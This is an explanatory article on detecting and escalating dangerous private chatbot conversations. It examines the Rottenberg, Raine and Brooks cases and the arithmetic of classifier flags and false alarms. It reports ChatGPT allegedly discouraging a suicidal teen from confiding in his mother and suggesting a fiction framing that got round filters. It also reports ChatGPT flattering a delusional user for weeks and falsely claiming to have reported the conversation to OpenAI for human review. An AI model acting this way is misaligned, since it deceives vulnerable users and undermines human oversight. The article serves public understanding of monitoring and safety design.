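# Who should notice when a private human-AI conversation goes wrong

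## Why no one else sees a conversation with a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use the best-known one, OpenAI's ChatGPT, every week for homework, job applications and recipes. Some also write to it about despair, fear or anger that they keep from everyone around them. When such a conversation turns dangerous, help may depend on a third party, meaning anyone other than the user and the chatbot who learns of the danger, but usually there is none. Companies, courts and legislators are now arguing over whether the third party should be a reviewer at the company, the police, a parent or a friend.

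Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. That July her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Her mother, Laura Reiley, later shared them with reporters for NPR's August 2026 story *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*. In the autumn of 2024 Rottenberg had given ChatGPT a prompt from Reddit that made it answer as a therapist called Harry. She asked it for morning routines, advice on medication and names for a puppy, and told it about her suicidal thoughts.

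Rottenberg's parents knew that she was anxious and slept badly, that she was losing hair and muscle, and, by Thanksgiving, that she called it depression. They noticed that she spent slow mornings on her phone. Even her best friend had to search her journals and voice memos for a reason after she died. Her therapist, according to Reiley, had no idea that she was suicidal. Only her ChatGPT log showed that in early November she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, as Reiley recounted in her essay for The New York Times, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Rottenberg also wrote to ChatGPT that she was not being truthful with her therapist, and that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not intend to.

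NPR's headline goes too far, though, because she did eventually tell someone. In mid-December she phoned her parents in an acute crisis, and they drove to another state to bring her home. She then assured them that it had passed. The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025) describes her volunteering at a soup kitchen, taking an acting class and looking after the new puppy in the weeks that followed. When her parents asked her to list the things she would do for herself each day, she gave them a thoughtful list that ChatGPT had generated, and they took it as a sign that she was thinking clearly. Her parents knew that there had been a crisis, but not how long it had been going on or that some of the evidence of her recovery came from ChatGPT.

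Reiley thinks that without ChatGPT her daughter would have told real people more and might be alive, though she does not think ChatGPT caused the death. Nobody can test this. Reiley also suspects that Rottenberg kept quiet with her therapist for fear of being sent to hospital, and Rottenberg would have had that fear without a chatbot. The case does show that a detailed written record of the danger existed for months while she was alive, and that none of the people trying to help her knew of it.

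### What "private" means for a chatbot

A conversation with a chatbot feels private because no other person takes part, but the provider has access to it. The user's messages go to the provider's computers, where the model generates a reply, and the provider usually stores the exchange so that the user can come back to it. Unlike some messaging apps, which encrypt messages so that the company carrying them cannot read them, a chatbot provider can read what it stores and run programs over it. OpenAI states in *Transparency & content moderation* that it monitors activity with automated tools and that staff may review what those tools flag. Most conversations are still private in the sense that no other person sees them, and reading more of them reduces the confidentiality that led users to speak.

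A company may also be able to search conversations for danger without doing so. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that in early 2025 the company's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Rottenberg died before the company began searching for self-harm, which it was doing by that November.

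Her prompt included an instruction not to refer her to any medical professional, according to The Times, and another not to betray her confidence, Reiley told RNZ in *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*. ChatGPT still repeatedly suggested professional care and gave her the number for the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, 988. The instruction to keep her confidence made no practical difference, since ChatGPT then had no means of alerting anyone.

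### Three ways a conversation goes wrong

In a suicidal crisis, as in Rottenberg's case, the user is thinking about ending their life or planning to. In a shared delusion, the user comes to hold a false belief, and the chatbot's replies confirm and elaborate it. In the third kind of situation, the user is planning to harm others and uses the chatbot as a confidant or a source of help. One person can be in more than one of these situations at once.

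People in a suicidal crisis often know they need help but hide it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity and read Rottenberg's log for NPR, saw shame throughout it. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association describes people who feel they would be a burden. A chatbot is available at any hour, does not judge, and cannot have anyone committed. These qualities make it easier to tell than a person, but they also make telling it less useful.

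Someone in a delusion has a different reason for not asking for help: nothing seems wrong to them. Fortune (2025) reported that Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent around three weeks in a delusion before a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free. ChatGPT had told him that he had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet. Some users in this state do contact other people, but to share what they think is good news. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a run of emails from people who believed their conversations with ChatGPT were shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. A relative might see only long hours on a phone and unusual excitement about a project.

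A user who is planning violence may have strong reasons to hide it, and the people in danger cannot ask for help because they have never seen the conversation. The text can also be hard to interpret, since people write about violence when they are angry, following the news or working on a novel. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that a user planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, means or timing.

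### How many people this concerns

The best available figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The head counts below are the post's percentages multiplied by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| What OpenAI estimated | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
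| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together, and they fit the three kinds of harm only loosely. Psychosis and mania are clinical emergencies, but a person can share a delusion with a chatbot without showing signs of either. Emotional attachment can pull someone away from the people who would notice a crisis, but it is not a crisis in itself. The post gave no estimate for users planning to harm others.

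OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem, and its safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations. The company warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on the total when cases are this rare. It also conceded that a system tuned to catch a useful share of real cases will produce some false positives, flagging people who are not in danger. It did not publish the sample size or an error rate. The numbers could be too low or too high. The suicide figure counts only users who were explicit, which leaves out anyone who hints, but some of the explicit users may have been writing fiction or testing the system. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional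 thinking.

Public reporting has updated the percentage more slowly than the user count. In August 2026, NPR applied the same 0.15% to 900 million users and arrived at more than 1.35 million people a week.

Very few of those people die that week. In September 2025, Altman made a rough guess that some 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT before dying by suicide (Fortune, 2025). He assumed that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that a tenth of them use ChatGPT, based on the share of the world that uses it rather than a count of cases. Even if all 1,500 had shown explicit signs in their final week, they would make up only about one in 800 of the 1.2 million people who did. Anyone who proposes to alert a third party has to say what should happen to the other 799, many of whom may be in distress and want help, though not necessarily from whoever receives the alert.

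### The chain from a message to a response

Every way of bringing in a third party runs through the same five links: detection, review, decision, recipient and response.

Detection means identifying a troubling conversation. OpenAI's tools for this include classifiers, programs that score how likely a message or conversation is to fall into a category such as self-harm. When the score passes a set threshold, the system flags the message, conversation or account. The chatbot's own model can also respond to danger in what the user writes, and a relative who happens to see the screen can report it to the company. A classifier can use only text and account activity, and sometimes there is too little of either. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how one chat may contain faint signs of harmful intent and a later one a harmless-looking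 request, with the risk apparent only when the two are read together. To address this, a model writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about the earlier chat, which the company keeps for a limited time and ChatGPT uses to shape its replies. In Rottenberg's case, detection in this basic sense was not the obstacle, since she stated her plan outright and ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone. However, no further step brought the conversation to anyone else's attention.

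A person first reads the conversation at the review stage. OpenAI's reviewers can see the flagged exchange, the surrounding messages and patterns in the user's behaviour over time, but not whether the user has a therapist, who else is in the house, or whether the plan is a scene from a screenplay. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, and The Times put ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 at 2.6 billion messages a day, which together imply about 1.3 million such messages daily. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the review team as tiny and unable to keep up.

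Someone must then decide whether to dismiss the case, escalate it for closer investigation, ban the account or tell an outsider. For the most serious cases, OpenAI's investigators use structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts, who see only what the company has on file. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to others, but that it was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. The company has described no route for telling an outsider about a delusional adult who threatens neither himself nor anyone else.

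The possible recipients are the police, a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's, and, since May 2026, an adult the user has named in advance. OpenAI describes this last option in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Parents and trusted contacts get a brief notice without the conversation itself, so someone who may have known the user for decades has only a few lines to judge from, while the reviewer who read the chat has never met the user.

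The response is whatever the recipient does next, such as calling the user, visiting them or sending a police officer. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, would shorten this process by having a trained crisis counsellor join the conversation while it is still going on. The user would then have help from someone with both the skill and the context, if there were enough counsellors and the user kept typing.

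An alert's value to a family depends heavily on its timing and content. A notice to Rottenberg's parents in early November would have reached them more than a month before she told them anything. The same notice in January would have reported that self-harm had come up, which they already knew. By then they lacked the content of the log, including the lies to her therapist and the source of the list, but OpenAI's notices omit conversation content to protect the user's privacy.

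## Adam Raine: automated flags and the arithmetic of false alarms

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents learned what he had told ChatGPT by searching his devices afterwards, much as Sophie Rottenberg's friend had searched hers. Their lawsuit alleges that a program had been scoring his messages for self-harm all along and had flagged hundreds of them, an allegation with no counterpart in Rottenberg's case. If so, the program detected at least some of the warning signs, but no one stepped in. Whether such flags should trigger a response depends largely on how many other people the same program would flag.

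### What the family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, sets out the family's account. The claims that follow are allegations.

Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and numbness, and in December he told it he found the thought of suicide calming. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. He described four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April and told ChatGPT it was the only one who knew.

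He seems to have wanted someone to know. After the second attempt, he tried to let his mother see a physical sign of it, and told ChatGPT that she had said nothing. Three days later, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence in his room so somebody would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and said it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to his mother about this kind of pain. The family also alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods and offered to help him write a note.

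Meanwhile, according to Edelson and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image for categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. It flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. The last image he uploaded, which showed his preparations a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0%.

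None of the flags stopped a conversation. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have ended the chats or sent them to human review, and they point out that ChatGPT refused requests for the text of a copyrighted book. ChatGPT suggested that Raine seek help, but those suggestions reached only him. OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching for self-harm, and alerts to parents did not exist until after the suit. The company was, by its own account, still not referring self-harm cases to the police that August.

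The passage that reports 377 flagged messages does not explain how the lawyers got the scores. They may have run the chats through OpenAI's moderation classifier after Raine's death, since OpenAI offers it to outside developers. If so, the scores show how the classifier rates his messages but don't establish what OpenAI had on file while he was alive. More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of them, scored 50% or less, so whoever counted them used a low threshold. The total may be damning, but judging that would require knowing how many other accounts collected 377 flags over those months, and how many of their owners were novelists, nurses or teenagers quoting lyrics.

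### OpenAI's answer, and where the case stands

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but "not caused by ChatGPT". Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported that they also argued he broke the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters by disguising his intentions. His family says ChatGPT itself suggested the disguise, by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of fiction.

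Outsiders can't easily check either side's account. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

These defences are mostly about causation and blame, and they barely address the flags. The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger, but each time, something in the system responded to signs of trouble and no person heard about it. Another part of OpenAI's answer is more of a problem for anyone who favours alerting a third party. Raine told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*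 (2025). If people around him already had hints, another hint might have changed little, though a plain statement that he had described several suicide attempts would have told them much more.

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raine case with eleven other suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, a move OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The judge froze all twelve cases, including any motions over the exchange of evidence, until a trial judge took over. By 1 December 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company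 responsible at all. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. It also remains an open legal question whether hundreds of flags obliged OpenAI to do anything.

### How a message becomes a flag

Developers usually build a text classifier by training a neural network on a large set of messages, each of which a person has labelled as self-harm or not. The classifier then handles a new message in four steps.

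1. The program splits the text into words and fragments of words and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. The network combines these lists, so that "kill" contributes something different in "kill the lights" than in "kill myself".
3. For each category, the network produces a single number, z, which can be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.
4. A formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2.2 gives about 0.9.

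Training adjusts the network until the messages marked as self-harm score close to 1 and the others close to 0. A score of 90% is therefore the estimated chance that the message belongs in the category, not the chance that the writer will attempt suicide. The program may give a high score to a line from a crime novel and a score near zero to a polite goodbye from someone in real danger.

The company then picks a threshold and flags every message that scores above it. A threshold of 50% would have flagged 181 of Raine's messages. Raising it to 90% would have left 23, losing seven of every eight flags on a person who really was in danger. How strict a threshold is depends on whether the company acts on messages or on people. If a single flag is enough to make someone look at the account, 23 are still plenty.

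A program that scores each message alone would also treat Raine's twentieth flag in a week exactly like his first. Tracking the proportion of his messages that drew a flag would not help either, because that proportion may hardly have changed while the number of flagged messages grew roughly tenfold. Edelson and colleagues allege that his use went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "chats" means messages, two or three flags a week in January and 20 a week in April would each be about 1% of his messages.

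The final image is the starkest example. Anyone who had read the preceding weeks would have understood it at once, and it scored zero.

There are several ways to make a classifier take a user's earlier messages into account. The simplest is to count an account's flags over a moving window, such as 14 days, and act when the count is high or rising. Another is to run the classifier on the whole conversation instead of the latest message, which takes more computing and still misses whatever the user wrote in other chats. A third is to carry notes forward from earlier chats, as OpenAI's safety summaries now do. The family's lawyers say that OpenAI already had the technology to analyse whole conversations while Raine was alive. All of these methods require the company to keep some record of a user's worst moments, which is itself a drawback.

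### Long chats weaken the model too

The chatbot is a separate program from the classifier and has its own safeguards. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that these safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules. A plausible reason is that the model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. Several hundred messages in an intimate tone strongly influence the next reply, and safety training on short exchanges may not be enough to counteract them.

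Edelson and colleagues cite figures from the technical document that OpenAI released with its GPT-5 model in August 2025. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, had scored 100% on resisting requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but it scored 73.5% on conversations with several rounds. The lawyers take this as proof that the earlier, single-question test was unrealistic. It's hard to disagree, though the longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, which would explain part of the drop. Both figures measure ChatGPT's replies, not how well the classifier spots a user at risk.

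OpenAI reported progress that October, in the same post that gave its prevalence estimates. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had picked because models were likely to fail on them. The company ran these tests itself and used its own definition of a good answer. Even specialists disagree about what a good answer is. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

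The newest lawsuit in the coordinated group concerns a death after those improvements. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. According to Focal News, his father alleges that his son began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March and asked it whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. A single unproven case can't show that the average reply has not improved, but it is a reason not to rely on the model alone to detect when a conversation goes wrong.

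### How many flags would be right

Suppose, then, that a company decides to act on flags. Three numbers describe how well that will go.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of people at risk whom the classifier flags. At 90%, it misses one in ten.
- *Specificity* is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone. At 99%, it wrongly flags one in a hundred.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct.

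The first two describe the classifier. The third also depends on how common the problem is, and it is the one that matters to whoever has to respond. If p is the share of users at risk, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The top line is the correct flags. The bottom line is all flags, correct and false.

A hypothetical chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 1.8 million people, are at risk in a given week. That rate is OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 1.62 million of the people at risk and misses 180,000. With 99% specificity, it also wrongly flags about 12 million of the 1,198.2 million users who are not at risk, so only 12% of its flags are correct. With 99.9% specificity, the false flags fall to 1.2 million, and 57% of all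 flags are correct.

| Share of users at risk (hypothetical) | Specificity | Correct flags per week | False flags per week | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 1.62 million | 12.0 million | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1.62 million | 1.2 million | 57% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10,800 | 12.0 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 10,800 | 1.2 million | 0.9% |

Even in the 57% row, reviewers would face about 2.8 million flags a week. If each reviewer read 500 a week, they would have under five minutes per flag in a 40-hour week, and the company would need about 5,600 reviewers. At 99% specificity, it would need about 27,000.

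The bottom rows cover events rarer than distress, such as a suicide or an attack within the week. Even with 99.9% specificity, more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong. For even half of them to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than nine people in a million. The assumed rate of one in 100,000 is also probably too high. Altman's rough guess of 1,500 suicides a week works out to roughly one ChatGPT user in 530,000. At that rate, about one in 600 of the same classifier's flags would identify someone who was going to die by suicide that week.

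The example also makes the classifier look better than it would in practice because it counts people, while a program like the one in the Raine case scores messages. In 2025, ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day, or about 23 per user each week. If a classifier has 99.9% specificity on each message and its errors fall at random, an ordinary user has a 97.7% chance (0.999^23) of getting through the week without a false flag. Specificity per person is then only 97.7%, and the 57% in the second row drops to about 6%. The true figure should be higher than 6%, because real errors are concentrated among people who write about death for innocent reasons.

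### What tests have measured

Companies publish very little that would show whether 90% and 99.9% are realistic. The best-sounding figure in the Raine case comes from Edelson and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's documentation as saying that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". Accuracy ordinarily means the share of all cases that a program gets right, which is close to useless for rare problems. If 0.15% of users are at risk, a program that never flags anybody is 99.85% accurate, which is higher than 99.8%, but it finds none of the users at risk. A more charitable reading is that sensitivity and specificity are both 99.8% for each user, which would make about 43% of flags correct in the hypothetical example.

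*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health Crises in Text-Based Conversations* (Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative test, of a filter made by the health technology company Verily. On 1,800 simulated messages that Verily had assembled for the purpose, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. When the same filter was tested on messages from a public dataset by the chipmaker NVIDIA, its sensitivity was similar, at 98.2%, but its specificity fell to 85.9%. In the hypothetical example, about 16% of flags would be correct with the first pair of numbers. With the second, about 1% would be correct, because the filter would wrongly flag some 169 million people a week.

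Nelson and colleagues also ran general-purpose filters from NVIDIA and OpenAI on the same material. For some types of crisis, these filters caught fewer than one case in ten. The makers of one of the products being compared had built the main test, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. Specificity of 99.9% on real conversations also seems more hoped for than demonstrated, because simulated messages contain far less of the song lyrics, gallows humour and homework on *Romeo and Juliet* that real users send by the million.

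All of this concerns detecting signs of a current crisis in a text. Predicting who will later die by suicide is harder and has been studied for much longer. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski, Pruitt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 studies with 64 statistical models, covering more than 14 million people. Given one person who later attempted or died by suicide and one who did not, most of the models assigned the first a higher risk at least 80% of the time. But because suicide is so rare, most models had a positive predictive value of 1% or less for suicide deaths, meaning that at most one in 100 people they flagged went on to die by suicide.

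Clinicians' questionnaires do a little better. Carter, Milner, McGill and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, pooled results for the risk scales used with patients and found that 5.5% of those rated high-risk later died by suicide. The figure for later self-harm was 26%, which is higher because self-harm has a far higher base rate than suicide.

Unlike these researchers, a chatbot company can see what the person wrote an hour ago. Medical records and questionnaires mostly reflect risk over months or years, while a message can contain a plan for tonight. Access to such messages might make short-term prediction considerably better, but showing that it does would require linking conversations to later deaths, which raises privacy problems.

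### What a false alarm costs

Even at these percentages, flags can be useful, because the harm of a false alarm depends on what it sets off. If acting on a correct flag does good b and acting on a false one does harm c, acting is worthwhile when the positive predictive value exceeds c/(b + c). If the good of showing a helpline number to someone who needs it is 50 times the harm of showing it to someone who doesn't, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A classifier whose flags are right 12% of the time easily exceeds that. If an unnecessary police visit does as much harm as a necessary one does good, the threshold is 50%. The same classifier falls far short, and the one with 99.9% specificity only just passes. These weights are invented, and people will disagree about them, but it seems hard to dispute that a police visit should require a higher threshold than a helpline number, which many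 of the people wrongly flagged may even welcome.

Raine had already received the least intrusive response. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT pointed him to help more than 100 times. Some of those messages may have delayed harm, but nobody can know. A response mild enough to justify using on thousands of strangers can be too weak for the person who needs it most. This supports responding in steps, with a helpline after one flag, human review after several, and a third party only after a person has read the conversation.

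Repeated flags would make such a series workable. In the hypothetical example with 99% specificity, one flag leaves a 12% chance that the user is at risk. A second flag would raise that to 92% if the classifier's mistakes on the same person were unrelated, but they are related. A novelist flagged on Monday for a chapter about suicide is likely to be flagged again on Tuesday for the same reason. If 30% of wrongly flagged users and 90% of those at risk get a second flag, two flags mean a 29% chance of risk. That is well below 92%, but it is more than double the chance after one flag, and requiring two flags cuts the number of accounts for human review from 13.6 million to about 5 million.

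A steep rise in flags over weeks should be even more informative, because a novelist is less likely to go from two flags a week to 20 while also spending more hours using the chatbot. OpenAI could show how much more informative by publishing how flags are distributed across accounts.

Waiting for a pattern delays any response, however, and misses people who write only once. Raine's messages drew two or three flags a week in December and more than 20 a week by April, so a rule that sent any account with ten flags in a week to a human reviewer would have picked him out at some point between those months. His first attempt was on 22 March, and the rule's value to him would have depended on whether he reached ten flags in a week before then.

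## Allan Brooks: a chatbot that falsely said it had reported the conversation

A rule that counts self-harm flags would have detected little in Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who spent three weeks of May 2025 believing he had found a formula that could break the internet, wrote mostly about mathematics, business plans and national security. But ChatGPT processed every message as he sent it, which no reviewer, parent or police officer could have done. If a model could recognise that a conversation was going wrong and tell someone, the months of delay in cases like Rottenberg's and Raine's might shrink to minutes. Near the end, ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI.

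### Three weeks of reassurance

The New York Times obtained Brooks's chat history, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the Times's account from August 2025. Brooks was 47 and divorced, with three sons, and had not finished high school. On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number, and the conversation moved on to physics. When he said scientists seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". By midnight, eight hours after his first question, he was asking whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy".

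Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. It wrote programs to test his theory and reported success even when they made little progress. It told him that the two of them had cracked the encryption that protects global payments and that he should warn people. He sent messages it had drafted to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT said the silence was a sign of how serious the findings were and that a security agency was probably watching him. He spent 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days, an average of 14 hours a day, and was skipping meals.

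Unlike Rottenberg and Raine, Brooks told people about the conversation while it was happening. He sent screenshots to Louis, his best friend of 20 years, who knew that the obsession was unhealthy. But ChatGPT had also written business plans that included jobs for Brooks's friends, and Louis and some of the others, who knew all about the conversation, came to believe in the discovery too and didn't raise the alarm.

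A professional might not have found the case clear either. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the log, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. A reviewer at OpenAI would have had to judge his condition without meeting him.

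### The report that ChatGPT never made

Brooks began to doubt the discovery when none of the experts he had written to would confirm it, according to Michigan Public (2026). ChatGPT still insisted that the work was sound. He then described the discovery to Gemini, which he used for his job, and Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He took this answer back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument.

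The end of the delusion was also dangerous. Brooks told Michigan Public that he felt shame and had suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT first responded to his distress at this point, after he wrote that the experience had made his mental health 2,000 times worse. It suggested a mental health professional and gave him a suicide hotline. A third party would have been useful then, even if nobody had noticed anything in the previous three weeks, and Brooks was asking ChatGPT to bring one in by reporting itself to OpenAI.

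ChatGPT told Brooks it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that it then claimed to have submitted several critical flags and said the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. Landymore writes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT said that phrases such as "report yourself" automatically triggered a critical flag and that OpenAI's safety teams would review the session by hand.

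ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or see whether an automated system had flagged the conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the log from Brooks. He had worked at the company for four years, but he found ChatGPT's account so convincing that he wrote to ask whether it had gained the ability to report conversations since he left. OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT could not file reports.

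ChatGPT's false claim to have reported the conversation fits the rest of the exchange, in which it had already claimed to have broken encryption and to be able to work on its own while Brooks slept. A language model generates plausible continuations of the preceding text, and a statement that the report has been submitted is a plausible reply to a demand for one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, calls chatbots "improv machines". Brooks was no better able to check the claim about the report than the one about encryption.

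A made-up confirmation can do more harm than an honest refusal, since someone who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Brooks kept looking and wrote to OpenAI's support team himself to say that ChatGPT had severely affected him psychologically. The first replies were formulaic and seemed to come from an AI. According to Landymore, the advice included how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Eventually an agent who seemed to be human wrote that the case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Nolan reports Adler's complaint that support did not pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that its responses to people in distress had improved since.

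Brooks himself reported the danger in plain words, with excerpts, and OpenAI still mishandled his report, so better detection would not have fixed the problem. Wilkins writes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler recommended, among other things, that OpenAI staff its support team with people trained to handle this kind of experience.

### What Adler found in the log

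Adler also asked whether OpenAI could have spotted the problem without Brooks's help. In March 2025, two months before the conversation began, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations, including tests of how far the chatbot validates the user. Adler ran some of them on parts of the log. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that in one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

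These classifiers scored ChatGPT's replies, while the flags in the Raine case were on what the user wrote. Scoring replies works well for detecting delusions. Brooks's messages were mostly questions and ideas about numbers, which a filter for self-harm or violence would have ignored, but ChatGPT's replies had an obvious pattern. Scoring the replies is also less intrusive than scoring the user's messages, but only slightly, since the replies repeat most of what the user has said.

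Adler's percentages come from a conversation already known to have gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often the same tests would flag a harmless one. Chatbots often agree with people, so suppose the classifier marks 30% of replies in ordinary conversations as unwavering agreement. In a run of 100 replies, chance alone would almost never push the count above 45, so a count of 85 would stand out. The false positives would come from conversations that are agreeable for good reasons, such as someone rehearsing for an interview or asking for encouragement after a bad week. OpenAI could measure how common those are by running the classifiers on a random sample of chats. Without that number, it is hard to say what should happen when a conversation is flagged.

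Still, the tools would very probably have flagged Brooks's conversation if anyone had been using them. Toner noticed ChatGPT's tone change from straightforward to flattering during the first discussion, and the conversation ran for another three weeks. OpenAI had called the work with MIT a first step and had not committed to using the classifiers. Adler told Nolan that the company could detect the over-validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

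A flag at that stage did not have to go to a person. Adler suggests nudging users to start new chats more often, which does little harm when the flag is wrong. That might not have been enough for Brooks, because ChatGPT had been able to draw on a user's earlier chats since February 2025, and Toner points out that a new chat with this memory switched on isn't really fresh. The nudge would work better if it also turned the memory off.

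### The same model judging its own chat

The simplest arrangement is for the chatbot to monitor its own conversation and respond when something seems wrong. This needs no extra reader and causes no delay. But ChatGPT helped produce the problem it was supposed to detect. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, so ChatGPT produced over nine-tenths of the record. GPT-4o, the model behind the conversation, could also process only about 128,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) at a time, less than a tenth of the record.

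Psychiatrists know a human version of this, in which one person's delusion spreads to someone close to them. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* explains that such cases often end only when the second person gets away from the first. It adds that a chatbot makes this harder, particularly if the user tells no other human about the ideas.

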